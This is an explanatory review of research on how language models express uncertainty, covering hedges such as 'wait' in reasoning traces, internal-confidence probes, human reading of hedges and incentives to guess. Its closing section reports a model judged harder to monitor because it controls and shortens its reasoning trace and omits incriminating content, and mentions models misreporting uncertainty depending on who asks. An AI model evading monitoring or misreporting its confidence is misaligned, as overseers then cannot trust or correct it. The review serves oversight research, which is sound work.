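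Guo and colleagues also used the logit lens to see how the model arrived at its confidence number. Before training, the last layers tended to produce high numbers for both right and wrong answers. After training, they more often produced low numbers for wrong answers. The researchers conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had. Their conclusion fits the probe results, but the change in the last layers could also reflect something the model learned during training.

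Training can also target how well a model's stated confidence matches its own answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) has a model state its confidence in each sentence and rewards it when the number is close to how much its samples agree. The model also predicts what share of its confidence numbers will match. If it predicts 60% and four out of five match, its self-assessment score is 1 − (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.96. Responses with better-than-average matches get extra weight when this score is high.

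Liu and colleagues trained on one dataset and report that the improvement carried over to other tasks, with results up to 63% better than those from ordinary reinforcement learning. A model can therefore learn to report its consistency across samples more faithfully in a single response, even though that response contains no record of the others.

Describing the whole distribution is harder because, in a single run, a model has to work out what its other runs would have said. It can summarize its possible answers well when it has samples in front of it, so text has enough room for the description. Kirchhof and colleagues tried to train models to do this without samples, but the skill didn't carry over to new questions. A stronger training method might succeed, so this failure doesn't show that words can't describe the distribution.

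## Do hedges in a reasoning trace track real doubt?

Reasoning traces with many hedges end in wrong answers more often than traces with few, so hedges carry some information about doubt. A single "wait" is much weaker evidence, because models write it about as often after their answer has stopped changing as before. A trace can therefore make a model look less sure than it is.

### Three uses of "wait"

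A hedge can report doubt, start a check, or be a habit of style. "Wait" plays each of these parts in the following invented trace, in which a model counts the days from 28 February to 3 March 2024:

> February has 28 days, so that's three days. Wait, I'm not sure whether 2024 was a leap year. It divides by 4, so it was, and the answer is four days. Wait, let me count them: 29 February, then 1, 2 and 3 March. That's four. Wait, so the answer is four days.

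The "wait" about the leap year expresses doubt, and the answer changes as a result. The "wait" before the count starts a check, which a careful writer might make even when nearly certain. The "wait" in the last sentence neither expresses doubt nor starts a check.

If hedges reflect doubt, they should be more common when the model's internal confidence is low. If they prompt the model to check its work, they can appear at any level of confidence, but the checks should sometimes change the answer. If they are only a habit, their frequency shouldn't depend on confidence.

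Training models to reason makes hedging much more common. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label 15,282 responses from 15 small models. Depending on the benchmark, reasoning models expressed doubt in 25 to 85% of responses, compared with 4 to 28% for ordinary models. Some of this hedging may be stylistic. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, found twice as much "performed hesitancy" (phrases that sound doubtful without pointing to any evidence) in essays by language models as in essays by people. However, the prompt told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may explain part of the difference.

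### Counting hedges

*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) makes the best case for hedges as a signal of doubt. Models differ in how they express doubt, so the method builds separate lists of hedges and verification phrases for each model. The researchers asked several language models for single words that express uncertainty or describe checking an answer. They kept the words that most of the models produced consistently, removed those whose meanings were far from the rest, and used the ten most typical words of each kind as seeds for the lists.

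They then took 90 traces from the model they wanted to assess and listed every phrase of one to three words that appeared in at least nine of them. An embedding model, which turns the meaning of a phrase into a vector, supplied a score for each phrase g:

Δ(g) = cos(g, verification seeds) − cos(g, hedge seeds)

A phrase counts as verification if its score is clearly positive and as a hedge if its score is clearly negative. The method ignores phrases with scores in between, and it doesn't require knowing which answers were right.

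For a trace with h hedges and v verification phrases, the hedge-to-verify ratio is

h / (v + 1)

For a trace with six hedges, the ratio is 2 if there are two verification phrases and 1 if there are five. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model acts on it. The full SELFDOUBT score is the model's stated confidence minus this ratio, after both are put on a common scale.

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Four provided full traces and three only summaries. The table shows average AUROC. Semantic entropy, the method that takes the most compute, groups ten sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across those groups.

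| Signal | All models | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT (ratio and stated confidence) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Trace length alone | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Unprompted hedges were about as informative as a confidence number that the prompt requested. SELFDOUBT did significantly better than semantic entropy with about a tenth of the compute. Its lead over length and stated confidence combined could be due to chance.

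The absence of hedges was the clearest sign that an answer was right. The quarter of traces without any hedges were right 96% of the time. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies that traces with at least one hedge were still right about 75% of the time, so hedges are poor evidence that an answer is wrong.

Models also vary widely in how often they avoid hedging. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries, 53% contained no hedges, compared with 4% of Qwen3 4B's traces. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven summaries without hedges, and three of them led to wrong answers. An overseer can't apply a rule learned from one model to another without checking it first.

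These AUROC scores compare answers to different questions, so hedges could score well by marking the hard ones. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 mathematics problems. Within each problem, they compared the responses that expressed doubt with those that didn't. In the reasoning version of the model, the accuracy of the two groups differed by only 0.6 percentage points. In the ordinary version, responses that expressed doubt were 9 points less accurate. So the reasoning model's hedges didn't help identify which attempts at a problem had failed. But the labels recorded only whether a response expressed doubt, and a count of hedges might have been more informative.

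### Hedges after the answer has settled

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in a trace after which the answer no longer changes. They cut each trace after every sentence, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's most likely answer and its probability. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in probability, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, where pᵢ is the probability after sentence i. For example, if the probability is 0.10 with no reasoning and 0.12, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.92 after sentences 1 to 4, the boundary is sentence 3, where the probability rises by 0.75.

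The rise was usually abrupt. On a set of competition mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's largest rise was typically 4.6 times its second largest. Depending on the questions, the boundary came 43 to 68% of the way through the trace in gpt-oss-20b and only 13 to 23% of the way through in Gemma 4 26B.

The researchers then counted sentences with "wait", "but" or a similar word among their first three words. In three models, these words were about as common after the boundary as before it, and no word became more common in all three models or less common in all three. Since most of a Gemma trace comes after the boundary, roughly four in five of its "waits" probably do too. A reader who takes each one as a sign that the answer is still open will overestimate the model's doubt. This is the main evidence that written reasoning can make a model seem more uncertain than it is.

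To check that the later text matters less, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the trace, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they left that part intact and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. When they changed half the numbers instead, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The later text therefore has less influence, but changing half its numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs.

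The result has two other possible explanations. One is that a "wait" after the boundary starts a real check that happens to find nothing wrong. The boundary is visible only in hindsight, so a check can be worthwhile even if it finds no error. For example, *DoubtLess* (2026) quotes a trace that has already stated how many divisors a number has and continues "But perhaps negative divisors?", which is a sensible question even though the answer stays the same.

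The other explanation is that the measured boundary may partly mark the sentence that first states the answer, because stating an answer in the trace raises its probability, while the hidden states still contain some doubt. The later text may also help the model judge its confidence, since removing alternatives and backtracking made stated confidence less accurate in experiments by Yoon and colleagues.

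Models repeat the same answer many times before they stop. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, examined three models with 32 billion parameters. In 84 to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average. At least half of the proposals before the last one were immediately followed by a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm".

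Cheng and colleagues also tested whether confidence affects how often models write backtracking words such as "wait". They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after every proposal, and found the direction in its hidden states that separates high ratings from low ones. Steering a model towards low confidence made a backtracking word 36 to 42 percentage points more likely to come next, and steering it towards high confidence made one 22 to 34 points less likely. Low confidence can therefore cause a model to write "wait", so the word isn't only a habit.

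In the reverse test, the researchers steered along another direction, which separates proposals that end the trace from proposals that don't. This changed the probability of "wait" just as much but hardly changed the confidence rating. Low confidence is therefore only one possible cause of a "wait". Without steering, a model's confidence ratings were only weakly related to whether it stopped.

### Probes and apparent deliberation

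A model's hidden states can also show whether it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer of the 671-billion-parameter reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from its hidden states partway through a trace. On a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. From the start of the trace, the probe had assigned a probability above 90% to the answer the model eventually gave.

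In 215 of 522 traces on general-knowledge questions, the probe's confidence started above 90% and stayed there. Another model labelled the steps that backtracked, reconsidered or reached a sudden realization. These made up 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident traces and 4.5% in the others. The figures support a weaker claim than Boppana and colleagues' conclusion that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the model's internal beliefs shift. The steps were only about twice as common in the less confident traces, and a consistently confident trace of 50 steps would still contain one on average.

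The link was weaker still within a trace. On the general-knowledge questions, reconsiderations appeared about twice as often in DeepSeek-R1's traces in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction. This increase did not appear on harder science questions, and in gpt-oss-120B's traces the words of reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also changed with the number of steps included in the window. Hedges are therefore more useful for distinguishing uncertain traces from confident ones than for finding where in a trace the doubt occurs.

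Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared wording with internal confidence step by step. A language model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways:

- by combining token probabilities across steps, with weights from the hidden states
- from how sharply the next-token distributions were peaked
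- from the share of ten new continuations that agreed with the original step

QwQ-32B's wording exaggerated its doubt according to all three estimates of its internal confidence. Its text had an average decisiveness of 0.63, while the estimates were 0.81, 0.69 and 0.76. On a set of very hard expert questions, its accuracy was 11% and its decisiveness was 0.55, so the extra doubt in its wording brought its expressed confidence closer to its accuracy. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear gap, with a decisiveness of 0.72 and estimates between 0.68 and 0.77.

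The size of these gaps depends on how the researchers converted each estimate to a scale from 0 to 1, and the estimates often differed for the same trace. Gani and colleagues found that reasoning training alone didn't bring models' wording closer to their internal confidence.

### Does "probably" always mean the same thing?

A model might use "probably" differently from people but still consistently, in which case an overseer could learn what the model means by it. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, but they studied short answers, not reasoning traces.

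Researchers measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more responses to the same question and finding the share that didn't contradict the sentence. They defined the meaning of a phrase as the average internal confidence of the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "probably" in two sentences with internal confidence of 0.9 and 0.7, its "probably" means 0.8. If it uses the word again in a sentence with internal confidence of 0.6, the error for that sentence is 0.2.

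Within one dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16. When the researchers learned the phrases' meanings from one dataset and applied them to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In most models, the same phrase tended to go with higher internal confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. An overseer who learns what "probably" means on easy questions may therefore trust the word too much on hard ones.

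A model can have low errors even when its hedges are uninformative. Gemini 3 Flash had some of the lowest errors, 0.09 within a dataset and 0.13 across datasets, but its phrases differed very little in meaning. If a model's "probably" and "possibly" both mean about 0.9, its usage is consistent, but readers learn little from which word it uses.

Most models' phrases ranked in a similar order across datasets, but this was partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without that category, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for one small Qwen model. In most models, whether the model hedges is therefore a more reliable signal than which hedge it uses. This fits the SELFDOUBT study, in which traces without hedges had high accuracy.

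### Hedges or just length?

Longer traces have more room for hedges and are also more often wrong. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, though the lengths of the two groups overlapped a great deal. A count of hedges might therefore only measure length.

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found that trace length ranked answers nearly as well as stated confidence, with an average AUROC within 0.03. They also counted "forking" tokens, the words at which the model's next-token entropy is highest on average, such as "maybe" and "wait". For one model, OpenThinker2-32B, the average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.73 for length and 0.74 for forking-token count. The best single word for each dataset, usually "maybe", scored 0.72 on its own.

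In the reasoning models studied, trace length correlated with the number of forking tokens, with a median correlation above 0.8. It is unclear which causes the other. A model that hedges at a steady rate will hedge more in a longer trace, but hedges can also lengthen a trace if each one starts another round of checking. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's traces were more than twice as long when the model had confidently favoured another answer before the boundary. At least some long traces therefore reflect real changes in which answer the model favoured.

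Devic and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Length still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones among questions of similar difficulty, and after they removed a feature of the training method that encourages long wrong answers. They conclude that reasoning training is what makes length informative, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On competition mathematics, length had an average AUROC of 0.87 for reasoning models and 0.88 for ordinary ones. It also transferred worst of the signals to other datasets, with a loss of 0.08 to 0.22.

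The hedge-to-verify ratio depends less on length, because hedges and checks both accumulate as a trace goes on. Doubling a trace with six hedges and two checks raises the ratio only from 2 to 2.4. On full traces the ratio had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for length, so it seems to measure more than length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled directly for length, and for differences between models and between problems. Wrong attempts at one set of puzzles contained about 0.4 more hedges per thousand characters than right ones. On another task the difference wasn't statistically significant.

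Confidence scores computed from token probabilities can also reflect a trace's length rather than the model's confidence. One popular method averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each trace by its lowest average. Mallappa (2026) tested it in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and sampling 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows how well each score separated right traces from wrong ones for the same problem.

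| Score | MATH500 AUROC | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length, shortest first | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Lowest average confidence | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Lowest average confidence, with the effect of length removed | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The confidence score was no better than chance once the effect of length was removed. This is probably because token confidence drifts slowly up and down, so a longer trace has more opportunities to reach a low point. The study covers only one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong traces to compare.

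Mallappa also measured token confidence around words such as "Wait". Confidence dropped sharply at the word and recovered over about 50 tokens, and the drop had the same shape in right and wrong traces. Wrong traces contained slightly more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 in right traces on MATH500, and 7.7 compared with 6.9 on GSM8K). So "wait" marks a point where the model is less confident about the next token, but this uncertainty has little to do with whether the answer will be right.

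### From the trace to the answer

Many users see only the final answer, so a doubt in the trace helps them only if the answer also expresses it. None of these studies tracks individual doubts from trace to answer. The closest evidence is on hedges in answers alone. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

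Some prompts in that study left out information needed to identify what the question was about. Models that answered anyway had to guess, and they were wrong 52% of the time. But only 27 of 471 such answers mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption first.

The reported figures imply that about 17% of all answers contained a hedge, whereas Nyandwi and colleagues found expressions of doubt in 25 to 85% of reasoning-model responses. Hedges may therefore disappear between trace and answer, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and questions. Summarizing may also remove hedges. Pandey and colleagues found no hedges in 35% of summaries, compared with 18% of full traces, but the summaries and traces came from different models.

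An answer can drop a hedge that appeared in the trace without misleading the reader. In the invented trace, the reasoning settles the doubt about the leap year, so the answer "four days" needs no qualification. If the model had only guessed that 2024 was a leap year, the same answer would leave out a doubt that the reader needed to know about. A useful experiment would be to sort the doubts in each trace into those that later reasoning settles and those it leaves open, then count how many of the open ones appear in the answer.

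## How well do people judge a model's uncertainty from what it writes?

A model's own probabilities predict which of its answers are right much better than people do. Hedges in an answer make readers more cautious, but longer explanations make them more confident in the answer without making them better at judging whether it is right. Phrases such as "likely" also lose information, because different readers take them to mean different probabilities.

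### The gap between the model and the reader

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants couldn't see. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

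The table shows how well each signal ranked right answers above wrong ones when participants read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Questions | AUROC of model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants were only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also thought the models were more accurate than they were. Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, which the researchers picked to cover the whole range of model confidence. As a result, GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of them and PaLM 2 on 50%, and participants had no reason to expect so many errors.

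In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied in length. Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain, but also when the explanation was longer, although long explanations didn't help them find the errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence giving the answer and how sure the model was. The explanations averaged at most about 115 words, far shorter than most reasoning traces.

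Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and ranked the answers better. But the readers' own answers to the questions were no more accurate, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. Even if a model conveyed its confidence perfectly, many errors would go undetected, because, as Yona and colleagues find, models' confidence signals typically have an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

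### Do hedges make people more careful?

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on hedging with 404 people. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that answered four of the questions correctly, and they could also follow links or search the web. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems").

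| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Own answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference to the group's results. But when the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedges reduced agreement by 14 percentage points and the first-person hedges by only 6, so it is unclear which kind works better.

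The researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges could still help because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

In the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, random hedges would probably do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above that level, hedges would have to appear mainly on wrong answers to be useful.

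People also respond to small differences in wording. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident", although few writers would intend such a difference. All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so part of the gap between those last two phrases may be due to chance.

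### Showing people the reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight science and mathematics problems from a competitive entrance exam. Most of them couldn't solve the problems but knew enough to follow an explanation. DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of each person's problems correctly. Five groups of 25 saw its answers, each with different material alongside, and judged whether each answer was right.

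| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, though readers of the trace did accept more than half of the wrong answers. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

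Readers were also poor judges of which traces helped them. They rated the trace as helpful for understanding the answer in 56.5% of cases. In those cases they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. These figures don't show whether hedges in the trace affected readers' judgements.

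In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one piece of model reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and short story was morally acceptable. They planted errors in some of the reasoning. They also edited the wording to sound hedged ("might", "perhaps") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"), or left it neutral. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones.

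Confident wording therefore made people less likely to criticize the text, while hedges made little difference compared with neutral wording. The percentages appear to include texts without errors, because readers found errors in 58% of the flawed texts on average, well above any of the three figures. So wording may have changed how willing people were to report an error rather than how well they could find one. It hardly changed how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

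If readers mostly ignore hedges in reasoning, a trace full of "wait" after the answer has settled may not make the model seem much less sure. But the participants judged moral questions on which they probably had their own opinions, and the edits didn't include words such as "wait". A better test would be to show people raw traces and ask them to estimate how confident the model is in its answer.

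Most users of the leading closed products see at most a summary of the reasoning trace, and Palod and colleagues report that this seems true of Google's products too. No published study seems to compare traces with their summaries to see which hedges the summaries keep.

Contradictions may be an easier warning to notice. Palod and colleagues report that *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

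### What does "likely" mean?

Discretization replaces many possible words with one. When a model expresses its confidence as a phrase, more information is lost, because the phrase replaces a range of probabilities with a single label. The reader then has to turn that label back into a probability.

Official definitions of "likely" differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 60–90% at NATO. A model following the first definition would use the same word at 67% and at 89%. Readers also differ, and *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that one person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. The range for "possible" is even wider, from 17% to 89% in studies cited by *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025).

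People can greatly misjudge the probability that a word is meant to convey. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands such words in medicine. On average, people took "rare" to mean a risk of about 10%. European guidelines for drug labels define it as 0.01% to 0.1%, so a typical reader would overestimate the risk at least a hundredfold.

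Readers interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" more accurately when a numerical range appears beside them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They scored each reply by dividing its overlap with the official range by the total span of the two. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 points out of 19, or 53%. The average score was 32% for phrases alone and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets beside the phrase. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, helped much less. Many readers gave a different range even when the official one was in front of them.

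Models give these words roughly the same meanings as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions. The models put the expressions in the same order as people, but usually gave slightly higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The paper also asked each model to turn a number into a phrase and, in a separate request, the phrase back into a number. For most models, the final number was close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

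A model may not use a phrase in its usual sense when describing its own answers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the probabilities that people assign to 115 phrases. They then prompted models to use such phrases in their answers and converted the phrases to those probabilities. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. In the eighth, GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, they did worse than chance, so a reader who took the phrases at face value would have tended to trust wrong answers more than right ones.

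Duan and colleagues therefore learn a separate number for each phrase from a model's graded answers. If 90% of the answers in which a model writes only "possible" were right, the method would move that model's "possible" towards 0.9, whatever people usually mean by the word. This makes the phrases more useful to software, but a reader who doesn't have the learned numbers will still misread the phrases. The numbers may also need updating for each kind of question, since Liu and Cohan found that a phrase's meaning shifts between datasets.

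A number avoids the ambiguity of a phrase but is still misleading if the model's confidence is wrong. Patients also seem to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words.

### Why models guess

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guidance page for product designers, encourages AI products to express doubt with phrases such as "I am 60% confident that" and "I'm not sure, but it seems". It also warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with real users. Hedging may also hurt a product commercially, since participants who saw first-person hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were less willing to use the system in future.

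Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state falsehoods partly because training and common tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60 points and makes no errors. If it guesses, on average it scores 70 points and makes 30 errors.

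A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

Guessing raises the expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than k/(1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, that threshold is 50%, so the model's 40 guesses would reduce its score from 60 to 40. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the existing benchmarks that dominate public rankings. They argue that adding separate tests for false statements wouldn't be enough, because the main tests would still reward guessing.

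The usual scoring penalizes "I don't know" more clearly than hedging. If a grader looks only at the answer, "It may be Canberra" scores the same as "It's Canberra". A scoring rule that includes stated confidence, such as the Brier score, would reward accurate hedging.

### Honest reports and calibrated reports

A model that gives a confident wrong answer may be overstating its confidence, or it may be as confident as it sounds but mistaken. The table shows three models that are each right 60% of the time.

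| Internal estimate | Stated confidence | Matches the internal estimate? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | No | No |
| 90% | 90% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 60% | No | Yes |

A reader can't distinguish the first two models, even by comparing stated confidence with accuracy, because both state 90% and are right equally often. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues found that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. These results show poor calibration, but they don't show whether the models misreport what their internal states contain.

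To check whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal estimate, researchers need a separate measure of that estimate, and the candidate measures often disagree. A mismatch with a probe isn't enough to call a report dishonest, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. The model's behaviour would be better evidence. If a model stated 90% confidence but consistently turned down bets worth taking at 70% confidence, it would be acting on a lower estimate than the one it stated.

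An overseer can correct either fault by rescaling the model's stated confidence using graded answers, though the correction may fail on new kinds of question. A model that misreports its uncertainty could also change its reports depending on who is asking, even when the questions stay the same. A correction learned during testing would then fail in use.

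## Can uncertainty be read from reasoning that is never written?

An overseer who distrusts a model's stated confidence can still search its reasoning trace for open questions and rejected alternatives, but this only works if the model reasons in the trace. The leading models can now do more reasoning without writing it down, and a model that reasons in continuous steps writes none of it down.

Probes and similar methods can recover some of this unwritten reasoning from a model's hidden states, including whether an answer is likely to be right. So far they have done this for small models on grade-school arithmetic. They are much better at predicting which problems a model will fail than at identifying which of its attempts at the same problem failed.

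### Why hard reasoning passes through text

Researchers call a model monitorable if an overseer can work out important facts about its behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Information moves through a fixed number of layers in a single pass, which is too few for a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before, so the model has to work through the chain in text.

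Suppose a problem takes 1,000 such steps and a model can do 100 of them in one pass. It needs ten passes, so it must write at least nine tokens before the answer, and an overseer can read them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking a model's reasoning traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. But Korbak and colleagues warn that this ability to monitor reasoning is fragile, and ask developers to study how to preserve it.

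The argument is weaker for doubt than for calculation. A model can be unsure after a single pass, for example by giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.5. A trace must include the intermediate results that later steps need, but it can leave out how close the model came to writing something else.

### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models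 other than reading the trace.

These tests looked for misbehaviour, not doubt. But a model that can control what its trace contains could also leave out its doubts.

Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that The Information cited an anonymous source who said Astra's architecture uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that he didn't deny using recurrence. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report on monitorability.

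Later commentary doesn't settle whether OpenAI uses recurrent depth. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, refers to OpenAI's "use of recurrent depth" as a fact, while another LessWrong post, from 5 December, still describes it as only reported.

Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes books on how to build language models, thinks Astra very likely uses recurrent depth. He explains the technique with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs each token through its 22 layers twice, so the token gets 44 layers of processing from 22 layers of weights. The model then chooses a token as usual and can still write a trace. In the example above, doubling the depth would cut the passes from ten to five. The model would still have to write, but twice as much unseen computation could go into each token.

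Raschka doubts that looping explains Astra's lower monitorability. He says Astra's system card (OpenAI's technical safety report) links the decline mostly to shorter, less informative traces. More capable models tend to write less anyway, because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, needs about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, but Raschka doesn't think Sol is much harder to interpret as a result.

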